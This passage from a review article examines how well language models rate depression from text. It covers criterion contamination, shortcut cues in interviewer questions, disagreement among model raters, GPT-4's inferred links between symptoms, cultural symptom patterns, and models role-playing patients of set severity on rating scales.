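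It also can't show how much of the fall from 0.90 to 0.57 is due to contamination. A life history contains less about symptoms than an interview that asks about all of them, so any reader would do worse with it. Clinicians could settle this by rating the life-history transcripts without seeing the diagnostic interviews. If they also reached about 0.57, the models would be using most of the symptom information in the transcripts.

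The three models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may well interpret a life history better, but they could not identify symptoms that nobody mentioned.

### Clues in the interviewer's questions

The interviewer's words in a transcript can also reveal the answer. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, trained two kinds of small model to detect depression in three collections of interviews. One version of each model received only the participant's words and another received only the interviewer's.

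On an Italian collection, the Longformer model reached an F1 of 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participant's. On held-out interviews from the English DAIC-WOZ collection, which Teferra and colleagues also used, Longformer did worse with the interviewer's words (0.53) than with the participant's (0.68), while a model based on keywords did slightly better with the interviewer's words (0.62) than with the participant's (0.59).

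The models relied on a few questions. One was "Do you still go to therapy now?", and the answer determined which questions came next. A model could learn which follow-up questions are associated with depression and ignore what the person said about their mood.

This shortcut may matter less for a general model that was not trained on the particular collection. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026), open models without such training saw only the interviewer's side of the DAIC-WOZ interviews and reached a median AUC of 0.59, not far above chance. Even so, a high score on a whole transcript is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the model's score on the interviewer's half alone.

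### Conversations that no scale produced

The obvious remedy is to test models on conversations held for some other reason. Researchers have done this in three different settings.

Tieleman and colleagues used people's first week of chats with Ash, a commercial AI mental health service. The users had filled in the PHQ-9 before their first chat. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 1,108 ordinary visits to primary care doctors in the Seattle area. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) used the full ChatGPT histories of 766 volunteers.

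| Conversations | Method | People tested | Share scoring 10 or more on the PHQ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with an AI mental health service | Qwen 3.5 27B, trained on users' PHQ-9 totals | 422 | 80% | 0.88 |
| Primary care visits | GPT-OSS 120B, with a prompt and no training | 1,108 | 23% | 0.77 |
| Everyday ChatGPT use | Counts of word categories, with training | 766 | 25% | 0.59 |

Accuracy falls as the conversations move away from mental health, but the methods also differ, so the table can't show how much of the drop comes from the conversations. Sehgal and colleagues' best predictor counted word categories such as pronouns and anxiety words, and a strong language model that read the chats might do better. It would still have little evidence to use, because even among people who scored 10 or more, only 5.7% of conversations were about mental health, compared with 3.1% among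 the others.

Tieleman and colleagues' result is the strongest of the three. The estimates correlated with PHQ-9 scores at 0.67 and were off by an average of 4.0 points. Judging from the spread of the scores, guessing the average for everyone would have been off by about 5 points. The estimate fell within one severity band of the true one for 88% of users.

The model did badly at the extremes because its estimates were too close to the middle. It recognised only 1 of the 29 users with minimal symptoms and 51 of the 127 with severe depression. An error of 4 points is close to the 5-point change that clinicians usually consider meaningful, so the model could easily miss a user who was getting worse. The team members work for Slingshot AI, which makes the service, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

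These chats are less independent of the questionnaire than the doctor's visits. People come to a mental health service to talk about how they feel, and many will describe the same sleepless week they have just reported on the form. Rating the chats is still a harder test than reading answers to the PHQ-9 itself, since nobody took the users through its nine items. But the questionnaire and the chat are both self-reports by the same person, so a user who exaggerates or plays down symptoms will probably do so in both.

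In the primary care visits, GPT-OSS reached an AUC of 0.74 from either the doctor's words alone or the patient's alone. Unlike the scripted interviewers, these doctors were responding freely, and a doctor who asks about mood may already have noticed something. A model that picks this up is useful for checking records but less useful for finding patients the doctor has missed. Counting word categories in the whole conversation, a much simpler method, also reached 0.74. So far there is little sign that detecting depression in these visits requires understanding symptoms.

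At the threshold with the best F1, GPT-OSS flagged 74% of the patients who scored 10 or more, and about 40% of the patients it flagged had scored that high. The recordings date from 2002 to 2006, and the automatic transcripts contained many errors, so modern recordings might give better results.

### Models that agree with themselves but not with one another

A Mirror evaluation may measure reliability, and Lin's study suggests that models are reliable in some ways but not others.

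Lin built 880 "raters" by combining 11 open models with different prompt wordings, answer formats and ways of calculating the score. Each rater estimated the PHQ-8 scores of the 189 people in DAIC-WOZ. The DAIC-WOZ interviews ask about people's lives and mood in general, and do not go through the PHQ-8 item by item.

Each rater's item scores were very consistent with one another (median internal consistency 0.91), but raters with higher internal consistency were not more accurate (the correlation was 0.02). Lin's explanation is that a model can form one overall impression of a person and apply it to all eight items, whether or not the impression is right. High internal consistency would be reassuring in a questionnaire, but here it could be a sign of that shortcut.

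The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in total scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed accounted for 10.5%. Two raters with a respectable AUC of at least 0.70 disagreed about whether a participant scored 10 or more for an average of 40% of participants.

Most of this disagreement came from differences in strictness. In their typical set-ups, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had nearly the same AUC (0.81 and 0.80), but Qwen would flag 24 of every 100 people and Mistral would flag 80. AUC doesn't capture this difference because it measures only how well a rater ranks people. Even reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

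Lin then used the real scores of 40 participants to adjust each rater's threshold. This raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement, to 20%. The remaining disagreement was about which people were the most depressed, and changing the thresholds can't fix that.

The largest model had about 21 billion parameters and none of the models wrote out their reasoning, so the leading models may be more consistent. Lin also had no clinicians rate the transcripts, and they might well have disagreed a lot too. But the finding is a reason not to treat one model's agreement with one clinician as a property of language models in general.

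A rater can also measure distress accurately but fail to distinguish depression from other kinds of distress. In Lin's study, the scores tracked symptoms of post-traumatic stress about as closely as they tracked the PHQ-8, although the two questionnaires correlated so highly in this sample (0.84) that any rater would have had trouble separating them. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026) describes a clearer case, a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues in which models scored depression and worry from people's answers in their own words. The combined models' scores correlated with a standard depression questionnaire at 0.83, which is higher than the questionnaire's own reliability of 0.78. But the models' scores for depression and worry correlated with each other at 0.88 to 0.95, so they would have done little to show whether a patient was depressed or anxious.

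### When the questionnaire may be wrong

Every test in this section so far uses a questionnaire or an interview as the correct answer. For some people that answer may be wrong, and a model that matched the questionnaire would then repeat its mistakes.

Tieleman and colleagues looked for such mistakes by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare 750 users' chats with their PHQ-9 answers. It found direct contradictions in 10.1% of cases, and in 33.3% of cases where the score was in the minimal band. In a typical contradiction, a user would answer "not at all" to the sleep item and then complain of sleeplessness in the chat. The paper reports no check of these judgements by clinicians, and some users' symptoms may have changed after they filled in the form and before they chatted later in the week. Still, errors in the scores probably explain part of the model's difficulty with low scorers.

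Alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising and describing one's own feelings, is a more serious problem for self-report. It affects an estimated 10% of the population. *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia* (Lam, Xian and colleagues, 2026) studied 299 Cantonese-speaking adults in Hong Kong, 194 of whom had a history of major depression. A psychiatrist interviewed each participant with the HAM-D and counted a score of 8 or more as current depression. Most participants also filled in the HADS-D, a seven-item self-report scale for depression, and an alexithymia questionnaire.

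The HADS-D had an AUC of 0.78 against the psychiatrist's ratings in people without alexithymia, and 0.35 in the 50 people who had it. An AUC below 0.5 means that a person the psychiatrist judged depressed usually scored lower on the scale than one judged not depressed.

The result is uncertain because only 15 of the 50 were not depressed. A standard approximation puts the margin of error at roughly 0.18 to 0.52, so the scale may have performed at chance in this group rather than below it. The gap between the two groups is much better established.

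The HADS-D flagged 39 of the 50 people as depressed and the psychiatrist found 35, but they disagreed about which people were depressed. At least 11 of the 15 people whom the psychiatrist judged not depressed had a history of major depression, and some of them may have still felt low after their sleep and appetite recovered. The HAM-D gives a lot of weight to bodily symptoms, while the HADS-D asks mostly about thoughts and feelings, so each could be accurate about the symptoms it emphasizes. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but argue that it cannot explain the gap between the groups because both groups took the same two scales.

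Lam and colleagues also trained eight language models to predict the psychiatrist's judgement. These were relatives of BERT, much smaller and older than the models behind chatbots. Their AUCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.96 in people with alexithymia and from 0.77 to 0.88 in those without it. The models therefore did no worse in people with alexithymia, whereas the self-report scale lost almost all its ability to predict the psychiatrist's judgement in that group.

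The result does not show that models can detect depression that patients cannot describe, because the models read transcripts of the HAM-D interviews from which the psychiatrist had produced the criterion. In this Mirror evaluation, the psychiatrist had already done the difficult part by asking follow-up questions until patients who struggled to name a feeling said something that could be scored. Patients had no such help with the HADS-D, so the comparison was uneven. Lam and colleagues list this among the study's limitations and recommend training models on ordinary consultations and free speech.

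Across all participants, the HAM-D and the HADS-D correlated at 0.56, almost the same as the 0.58 between the diagnostic score and the PHQ-9 in the university sample. Established measures of depression agree only about this well when applied to the same people, so GPT-4 Turbo's 0.57 from a life history is roughly the agreement to expect between a questionnaire and a clinician. It may be unreasonable to expect much more of a model until researchers have a better criterion. One such criterion could be a joint judgement by several clinicians, based on interviews, medical records and relatives' reports, as long as the model reads none of that material.

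## How models link one symptom to another

A rater can score sleep from the sentence "I lie awake most nights" alone, but needs outside knowledge to judge how tired the person probably is. Linking symptoms is therefore a stronger test of understanding than scoring a single item. No anchor on the PHQ-9 mentions that people who sleep badly tend to be tired, so a model cannot find that link by matching a complaint to the form.

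The links also have to differ in strength, because a model that judged only overall severity would link every symptom to every other about equally.

### Reading the links from a model's scores

Researchers can work out many of the links a model makes between symptoms from its scores, without examining how it represents symptoms internally. They have the model score the same items for several hundred people and then analyse the scores in three ways.

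The nine PHQ-9 items form 36 pairs. For each pair, researchers correlate the model's scores on the two items and compare the result with the correlation in people's own answers.

*Item ranks by severity.* Many mildly depressed people report tiredness, while suicidal thoughts are more common in severe depression. The Rasch model, a standard statistical model of test answers, expresses this as a formula:

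chance of scoring above 0 on item i = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − bᵢ))

Here θ is how depressed the person is, and bᵢ is the severity at which half of people score above 0 on item i. Sorting the items by b orders the symptoms from early to late. This order mostly reflects how many people score above 0 on each item, so it provides less evidence about links between symptoms than the other two methods.

*Regression of unstated symptoms on stated ones.* Researchers take the people who did not mention a symptom and ask which of their other symptoms best predict the score the model gave them for it:

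sᵢ(unstated) = Σ βⱼ × sⱼ(stated), summed over every symptom j other than i

The model's score for an unstated symptom is approximately a weighted sum of its scores for the stated ones. The weight βⱼ is how many points the estimate rises for each extra point on symptom j, with the other symptoms held constant.

### What GPT-4 inferred from 955 essays

Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression*, applied all three methods to the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Gu and colleagues had already collected the data from adults in the UK and the US, about a quarter of whom reported a diagnosis of depression. Each person wrote at least a paragraph on whether they had been depressed in the past two weeks, then filled in the PHQ-9. The analysis covers 955 essays, and two psychology experts also scored a random 209 of them.

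The prompt told GPT-4 to score the symptoms the essay clearly stated and to quote the evidence. GPT-4 then had to estimate a score for every remaining symptom, "factoring" in the scores it had already given, and add up the total.

One writer felt overwhelmed by domestic and financial responsibilities, resented the lack of help, and avoided people for fear that "the mask might slip". GPT-4 gave 2 points for depressed mood and 2 for worthlessness or guilt. It also gave 1 point each for loss of interest, sleep, fatigue, appetite and slowed or restless movement, none of which the writer had mentioned. Its reason for the appetite score was that "stress often affects eating habits". GPT-4 labelled the total of 9 moderate, although 9 is in the mild band.

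GPT-4's total scores correlated with the experts' (about 0.81) nearly as well as the experts' scores correlated with each other (0.83). GPT-4's totals also correlated with the writers' own PHQ-9 totals (0.70) about as well as the experts' did (0.68). Two members of the team co-founded a company that uses language-based assessments to diagnose mental health problems, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

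The item scores were more uneven. The table shows how each model's score correlated with the writer's own, separately for essays where the model found the symptom stated and essays where it had to infer it.

| Symptom | Essays stating it, according to GPT-4 | GPT-4, stated | GPT-4, unstated | GPT-5, stated | GPT-5, unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 96% | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
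| Loss of interest | 54% | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Fatigue | 25% | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Worthlessness or guilt | 24% | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Sleep problems | 11% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Trouble concentrating | 9% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 6% | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Appetite change | 5% | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Slowed or restless movement | 3% | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
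| Average | 26% | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

GPT-4 scored every symptom better when the writer stated it. Some results for stated symptoms come from small samples, such as about 53 essays for suicidal thoughts and 32 for movement. On average, GPT-4 classified only a quarter of the symptoms as stated, so it inferred about three quarters of its scores.

The regression shows which symptoms GPT-4 used to infer those an essay did not state. It estimated low mood mainly from loss of interest (β = 0.60), loss of interest from low mood (0.49) and trouble concentrating (0.24), and sleep problems mainly from low mood (0.26). GPT-4 gave nine out of ten people a 0 or a 1 for sleep, so a weight of 0.26 means roughly that one extra point of low mood raised the sleep score from 0 to 1 in a quarter of essays.

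Stated sleep problems raised GPT-4's estimates of fatigue (0.18) and appetite change (0.24), but neither stated fatigue nor stated appetite change reliably raised its estimate of sleep problems. Nearly every stated symptom raised its estimate of fatigue. The link from sleep problems to fatigue was no stronger than the link to appetite change, which is odd if the model understands why poor sleep makes people tired.

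The largest weight is among the least certain because GPT-4 treated low mood as stated in 96% of essays, leaving only about 34 for estimating what it does when low mood is unstated. The weights for inferring sleep problems are more reliable because they come from about 850 essays.

### Suicidal thoughts and slowed movement

The correlations between GPT-4's item scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.78, and those between the writers' own answers from 0.38 to 0.78. The two sets were similar for seven of the nine symptoms. GPT-4 linked suicidal thoughts too weakly to the other symptoms, and slowed or restless movement too strongly.

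The spread of the scores may explain both errors. On the questionnaire, 40% of the writers reported some thoughts of death or self-harm, but GPT-4 gave only 12% a score above 0. A score that is 0 for almost everyone tends to correlate weakly with other scores. The weak link may therefore arise because GPT-4 assumes writers have no suicidal thoughts unless they mention them, in which case it is little evidence of whether GPT-4 associates suicide with depression.

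GPT-4 gave 45% of people a 1 on the movement item and almost nobody a higher score, though it found the symptom stated in only 3% of essays. It probably added the point for people who seemed depressed overall, which would make the item correlate with the others more strongly than real restlessness or slowing does. GPT-4's explanation for the overwhelmed writer's score was that avoiding people might indicate slowed movement.

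The experts also had trouble with these two items. Their scores correlated with the writers' own at only 0.30 for suicidal thoughts and 0.14 for movement. The essays often contain too little information to score these items, and a clinician would ask about them. A rater who scores suicidal thoughts as 0 whenever an essay doesn't mention them will be wrong about many people.

GPT-4's ranking of the items was close to the ranking from the writers' own answers. Both had depressed mood, fatigue and loss of interest in the top three places and suicidal thoughts last, and no item's rank differed by more than one place. GPT-4 therefore distinguished common symptoms from rare ones well.

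### What changed with GPT-5

GPT-5, released in 2025, agreed slightly less well with the writers' totals (0.68) and less well on every item. Ganesan and colleagues attribute the drop to GPT-5's links between symptoms, which were weaker than those in the writers' answers. GPT-5 also ranked sleep problems, fatigue and appetite change two places later than in the writers' answers, meaning it found them in fewer people relative to the other symptoms.

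GPT-5 did as well as GPT-4 on symptoms stated in the essays. It did worse on unstated symptoms, except for low mood and loss of interest, which it inferred better than GPT-4. When an essay did not state suicidal thoughts, GPT-5's estimate of them was almost unrelated to the writer's answer (0.05).

Weaker links are not necessarily worse. A model that did not infer poor appetite from low mood would agree less with the questionnaire, because many people with low mood do eat badly, but it would be more faithful to what the writer said. Overall, GPT-5 did no worse than the experts, whose totals also correlated with the writers' at 0.68.

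### Links that the prompt asks for

These findings need some caution because GPT-4 would probably have linked some symptoms whatever it knew about depression. The prompt required a score for every symptom and told the model to base its estimates on the symptoms it had already scored. GPT-4 found appetite change stated in 5% of essays and movement in 3%, so the correlation between those two items is almost entirely between estimates.

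How models are told to score unmentioned symptoms can also change who counts as depressed. In Lin's study of 880 model raters, one of the five prompts told the models to score a symptom as "not at all" if the interview didn't cover it. The median share of people flagged as depressed was 27 percentage points lower with that prompt than with the others.

The experts and GPT-4 had the same instructions. This makes the comparison fair but may have raised their agreement, since both inferred unstated symptoms by the same rule. The writers' own answers are a better check, because nobody told the writers to make their symptoms consistent. GPT-4's estimates of unstated symptoms had an average correlation of 0.39 with those answers.

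This is better than guessing at random, but it doesn't require knowing how particular symptoms are linked. Even the least related pair of items in the writers' own answers correlated at 0.38, so someone who knew only a writer's answer to one other question could have done about as well. To show that a model knows more, researchers would have to compare its estimates with those of a simple program that gives every unstated item the same score, based on how depressed the person seems overall.

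### Links that come from the wording

A model's links between symptoms might also come from the wording of the questionnaire. *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales* presents a language model trained to predict how people's answers to survey items will correlate, and it does so accurately from the wording alone. A model could therefore produce a realistic table of links between symptoms without any information about the people the table is supposed to describe.

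*COMPASS 2.0* (Lin, 2026) tested how much this matters when software scores real speech. It used 189 interviews from the DAIC-WOZ collection and 86 from a related one, with 25 items from the PHQ-8 and a checklist for post-traumatic stress. Of the three scoring programs, all much simpler than a chatbot, two measured how similar a person's words were to each item, and the third classified the words as supporting or contradicting it.

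In the first set, the correlations between one similarity program's item scores matched the similarity of the items' wording at 0.68 and people's own answers at 0.42. After Lin allowed for the wording, the match with people's answers fell to 0.03. In the second set, it fell from 0.36 to 0.13. Both questionnaires ask about sleep in nearly the same words, for example, so any mention of sleep raises both scores whether or not the two problems occur together in that person.

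Lin then reassigned each participant's questionnaire answers to someone else. The match between the two patterns of correlations did not change, because a table of correlations between items doesn't record who gave which answer. The match between each person's PHQ-8 score from speech and their questionnaire total did change, falling from 0.54 to around zero for the program that judged support and contradiction.

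Likewise, if everyone in the essay study had swapped questionnaires, GPT-4's links between symptoms would have resembled the writers' just as closely. Only the person-by-person results, such as the 0.70 for total scores and the 0.39 for unstated symptoms, show that GPT-4 was responding to the individual writer.

Lin also found that speech carried more information about how distressed a person was overall than about which symptoms they had. But the study could easily have missed moderate links, and a large model may use context that these programs ignore.

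Human trainees also learn from textbooks that poor sleep and fatigue go together, so having learned it from text doesn't disqualify a model. But knowing which symptoms usually occur together can mislead a rater about a particular patient. A useful test would be an essay by someone who sleeps four hours a night and says they are full of energy. A model that scored their fatigue as high would be relying on the usual pattern instead of what the person wrote, and would miss a possible sign of mania.

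### Testing the links across cultures

If a model has learned from clinical writing how symptoms are linked, its links should change when that writing describes a different pattern. Many clinical studies report that depressed people in Western countries emphasise sadness and loss of interest, while those in East Asia more often report somatic symptoms such as fatigue. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An et al., 2025) tested whether models reproduce this difference.

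Each model was told that it was a person with depression from one of six countries and asked to choose the symptoms it was experiencing. The Western personas were American, Canadian and Australian, and the Eastern ones were Japanese, Chinese and Indian. The list had 14 symptoms, five somatic and nine psychological. Each model chose one, three or five symptoms, 100 times per setting. In a second version of the prompt, the model was also told to consider which symptoms people from its culture were likely to express.

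The measure of cultural alignment, A, is the difference between two proportions:

A = P(somatic | Eastern persona) − P(somatic | Western persona)

A positive value is the clinically expected result. When GPT-4o could choose only one symptom and the prompt mentioned culture, its Eastern personas chose a somatic symptom 73% of the time and its Western personas 38%, so A was 0.35. When the prompt didn't mention culture, the figures were 64% and 67%, and A was −0.03.

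Five models were tested in English with three numbers of choices and two prompts, giving 30 settings. Only three settings showed the expected pattern, all with a single choice. These were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B with the cultural instruction, and Qwen 2.5 7B without it. Gemma 7B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 never showed the pattern in English. All the models except GPT-4o were small, and all five date from 2025 or earlier.

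Sakai and colleagues then wrote the prompts for the Eastern personas in Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. With these prompts, A rose in 15 of the 30 settings. It rose in all six DeepSeek settings, by 0.14 to 0.23, and fell in all six GPT-4o settings. The average over all the models did not reliably improve. The Western personas still had English prompts, so a rise could come from the language itself rather than from anything the model knows about depression in that country.

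### A fixed ranking of symptoms

The models mostly chose the same symptoms whatever the persona's nationality. On a scale where 1 means a persona chose the symptom every time, fatigue averaged 0.62 with English prompts, depressed mood 0.59 and loss of interest 0.39. Indecisiveness (0.02), poor memory (0.01) and suicidal thoughts (0.00) scored lowest. With prompts in the local languages, fatigue and depressed mood stayed at the top, while anger and irritability rose from 0.22 to 0.41 and overtook loss of interest.

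This ranking explains why A was so often close to zero. A persona that always chooses fatigue, depressed mood and loss of interest chooses one somatic symptom out of three, whatever its nationality. When asked in English to choose three symptoms, Qwen and Gemma chose somatic ones 33% of the time for both Eastern and Western personas. A persona with no nationality gave nearly the same answers, so the fixed ranking does not look like a specifically Western default.

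Sakai and colleagues think the ranking reflects how often each symptom appears in the training data, and that safety training may explain why the models avoided suicidal thoughts. GPT-4 and the essay writers ranked the same three symptoms highest, so the models' ranking is a reasonable picture of what is common in depression, but it barely changes with the person described.

A model that gives the same answer for Japan and the United States may still have learned that symptom rates differ between them. If fatigue is the most common symptom in both countries, it is the best single guess for a patient from either, even if it is much more common in one.

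A reverse version of the test makes this explanation less likely. It gave the models one symptom and asked which of two nationalities was more likely to express it. In English, only 4 of 40 settings matched the clinical pattern, and in 31 the model favoured the same nationality for both somatic and psychological symptoms. When prompted in Chinese, DeepSeek attributed every symptom to the Chinese person over the Canadian. It had apparently learned to associate the language with depression in general, rather than a culture with particular symptoms.

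### How firm is the difference in people?

Failing this test counts against a model only if the clinical pattern is real. Evidence for the pattern includes a 2001 study by Parker and colleagues, in which 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients presented with somatic symptoms, compared with 13% of white Australian patients. The most widely accepted explanation, according to Sakai and colleagues, is that people who fear the stigma of mental illness find it safer to describe their distress in physical terms.

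If that explanation is right, the difference lies partly in what people choose to tell a doctor, and it could shrink when researchers ask in another way. Sakai and colleagues cite three studies, including a 1999 international study by Simon and colleagues, as evidence that the pattern depends on whether researchers use interviews or questionnaires. This also makes the basic prompt ambiguous, because it asks which symptoms the persona is *experiencing*, whereas much of the clinical research concerns which symptoms people *report*. GPT-4o's large gap appeared only when the prompt asked about expression.

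The clinical studies also disagree about individual symptoms. Parker and colleagues found that Australian patients reported depressed mood more often than Chinese patients did. A 2013 study by Dere and colleagues found depressed mood more often in Chinese patients than in Canadians of European descent. A model would lower its A score if its Chinese persona chose depressed mood, even though that answer would agree with Dere and colleagues. Their study also found that the usual East–West difference does not necessarily hold for atypical somatic symptoms, such as sleeping or eating more than usual.

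The symptom list may also have made the pattern harder to reproduce. It came from DSM-5 and has no item for pain, a somatic symptom that the clinical studies emphasise, so no persona could choose it. Country is a crude proxy for culture, especially in India and China, where customs and languages vary widely.

The models failed to reproduce a published average, but the size of that average depends on the symptom and the method, so this is weaker evidence against them than a wrong score on a scale with fixed anchors. A model whose predictions differ strongly by country could also do harm. Sakai and colleagues suggest that a mental health chatbot might emphasise somatic symptoms for users from Eastern countries, but such a chatbot could fail to ask a Japanese user about low mood. The effect of describing a patient's background also varies with the model and the task, and *Plausible Patients,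 Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) found that the correlations between simulated patients' symptoms shifted with their demographic group.

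## Answering a scale in the role of a depressed person

Researchers have also had models answer a full rating scale as a person in a given role, such as someone with moderate depression, and checked whether the total score falls in the severity band for that role.

A model that answers a scale in the role of a depressed person is describing an imagined patient. By contrast, a study described by The Decoder treated models such as Grok and Gemini as therapy clients and had them answer scales about themselves.

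The role can also be a real person. In one prompt, Lin told the model to imagine being the participant in an interview and to answer the PHQ-8 as that person would, so that Lin could compare the result with the participant's own answers. When the role is only a label, researchers have no such answers and compare the total score with the label.

### An early experiment

In *A Study on the Performance of Generative Pre-trained Transformer (GPT)* (July 2023), Cai, Zhang and colleagues had a model play a depressed person on the GDS-15, the SDS and the 17-item HAM-D. The model answered the first two scales in that role. Because the HAM-D is a scale for clinicians, the model played the patient, imagined a doctor assessing that patient, and reported the doctor's score for each item.

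The first experiment had two roles, a depressed person and a normal one. Every form from the depressed role scored as depressed on all three scales. Every form from the normal role scored as normal on the GDS-15 and the SDS, as did 90% of those on the HAM-D.

The second experiment had four roles: normal, mildly depressed, moderately depressed and severely depressed. For each role, Cai and colleagues report sensitivity, the share of that role's forms that scored in its band, and specificity, the share of the other roles' forms that scored outside it. They do not say how many forms the model filled in for each role, but all the percentages fit ten forms per role (40 per scale) or a multiple of ten. The table assumes ten and gives the number of forms that scored in the right band.

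| Role | GDS-15 | SDS | HAM-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Mild | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Moderate | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Severe | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Total, out of 40 | 20 | 29 | 25 |

On the GDS-15, the severe role's specificity was 33%, so only 10 of the 30 forms from the other roles scored outside the severe band. Those must be the 10 normal forms, which means all 20 mild and moderate forms scored as severe.

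Across the three scales, at least 40 of the 43 misses in the mild and moderate roles were too severe. On the SDS, no form from another role landed in the normal band, so all five misses in the mild role were too severe. Only one form from another role landed in the mild band, so at least four of the five misses in the moderate role were also too severe. By the same reasoning, at least 11 of the 13 misses on the HAM-D were too severe.

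Some of the published figures are misleadingly high. The mild role on the GDS-15 has a specificity of 100% and an accuracy of 0.75, although none of the model's forms, in any role, scored in the mild range. The 30 forms from the other roles all count as correct because they were not scored as mild.

Cai and colleagues do not identify the GPT version, quote their prompts or report the total scores, so readers can't tell whether a form missed its severity band by one point or by 20. They also do not state which cut-offs they used, and cut-offs for the HAM-D vary.

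### What a matching total proves

Cai and colleagues treat the match between the totals and the expected results as a measure of how well GPT understands the symptoms of depression. The first experiment is weak evidence of that understanding, because a program that always picked the gloomiest answer for the depressed role and the most cheerful one for the normal role would have had a perfect score on all three scales. It could do this by ranking answers by how unhappy they sound, without distinguishing depression from other kinds of misery.

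The second experiment is harder to pass, but passing it would still be weak evidence of understanding. The expected result comes from the label in the prompt, and there are no answers from real patients with mild or moderate depression to compare against. A total of 12 on the PHQ-9 is in the moderate band whichever symptoms produce it, including combinations that clinicians rarely see. The scales and their cut-offs are also public, so a model could work backwards from the word "moderate" to any set of answers with the right sum.

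GPT evidently did not reliably look up the cut-offs and work backwards from them, since that would have put every form in its band. On the GDS-15, the results are what one would expect if the model had ignored the words "mild" and "moderate" and played a severely depressed person each time. On the other two scales those words had some effect, but the model still tended to exaggerate the severity. These errors are failures of grading, one of the six abilities.

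Degrees of severity are unusually difficult to convey on the GDS-15 because it allows only "yes" and "no". On the SDS, a mildly depressed person can report most symptoms as occurring only some of the time. On the GDS-15, severity is the number of symptoms reported, and a person must deny between seven and ten of the 15 to score in the mild band. A model that treats mild depression as a weak form of every symptom cannot express this with yes-or-no answers.

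Cai and colleagues also suggest that scales with more answer options may assess depression more appropriately, because GPT did better on them, and that GPT could help researchers design better scales. This doesn't follow, since a scale that suits a model may not suit patients. The GDS-15 is also intended for older adults, which Cai and colleagues mention but did not investigate.

One could also defend the model's exaggeration, since "mild depression" may refer to a diagnosis rather than a PHQ-9 score range. A diagnosis requires five symptoms, and answering "nearly every day" for each gives a score of 15, which is already in the moderately severe band. A model that interpreted the label as a diagnosis could therefore reasonably score above the mild band.

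### Newer models

*The Average Patient* (2026), by researchers at the University of Notre Dame and Simon Fraser University, tested this defence by giving the PHQ-9 to 17 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Each model filled in 50 forms per role, with the items in random order.

| Role | PHQ-9 band | Median total |
|---|---|---|
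| Mildly depressed | 5–9 | 12 |
| Moderately depressed | 10–14 | 17 |
| Moderately severely depressed | 15–19 | 21 |
| Severely depressed | 20–27 | 25 |

The first three medians are each one band too high. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of the forms for these three roles scored above the right band. But the models put the four roles in the right order, so they understood the labels as degrees of severity.

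The researchers then told two of the models only that daily life was mildly affected, without a severity label that could be mistaken for a diagnosis. Between 94% and 98% of the forms still scored above the mild range. Such a mistake therefore explains little of the exaggeration, at least for those two models.

*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a better reference. The researchers used five published case descriptions of patients whose scores on a standard questionnaire were known. They removed the scores from the descriptions and had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4, play the patients.

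All six models scored too high on average, by 0.7 to 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 6. They came within about 0.4 points of the most severe patient's score (5.25) but exceeded the mildest patient's (2.64) by 1.4 to 2.7 points. Healthy personas scored near the bottom of the scale. Haase and colleagues call this lack of intermediate scores a "missing middle". Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern with depression three years earlier.

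The amount of detail in the prompt had almost no effect on the scores. Some prompts contained the full case description, and others gave only the diagnosis, age, gender, body mass index and the frequency of certain behaviours. This difference accounted for 1% of the variation in scores, while the choice of model accounted for 49%. The figures are rough because there were only five cases, but they suggest that the models answered mainly according to the diagnosis and made little use of the patient's history.

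Models' answers can also be compared with those of the general population. Keough had four models produce 28,800 sets of PHQ-8 answers for simulated people from 120 demographic groups and compared them with data from a large US health survey. Individual cases looked sound. Of those with elevated scores, 97.3% had depressed mood or loss of interest, as DSM-5 requires. Taken together, though, the simulated people did not resemble any real population, a problem that checking forms one at a time would not reveal.

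### Personas that answer in conversation

A simulated patient can also talk to an interviewer, who then estimates the score. In *TalkDep*, Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025) built 12 such personas with the help of three clinical psychologists. Each has a name, a life history, a way of speaking, up to four main symptoms and a preset BDI-II total, from 5 for Noah to 40 for Maria.

A language model first wrote five sample conversations between each persona and a therapist. A second model read them and estimated the persona's BDI-II total. If the estimate was within five points of the preset total, the conversations became part of the persona's prompt. Otherwise the first model wrote new ones.

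Wang and colleagues checked the finished personas in two ways. In the first, four open models read transcripts in pairs and judged which persona was more depressed. The best, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was right for 57 of the 66 pairs. Based on the published error rates, it correctly ordered 49 of the 54 pairs from different severity levels and 8 of the 12 from the same level. The conversations therefore reflected the order of severity, but any persona could still be much more depressed than its preset score indicated.

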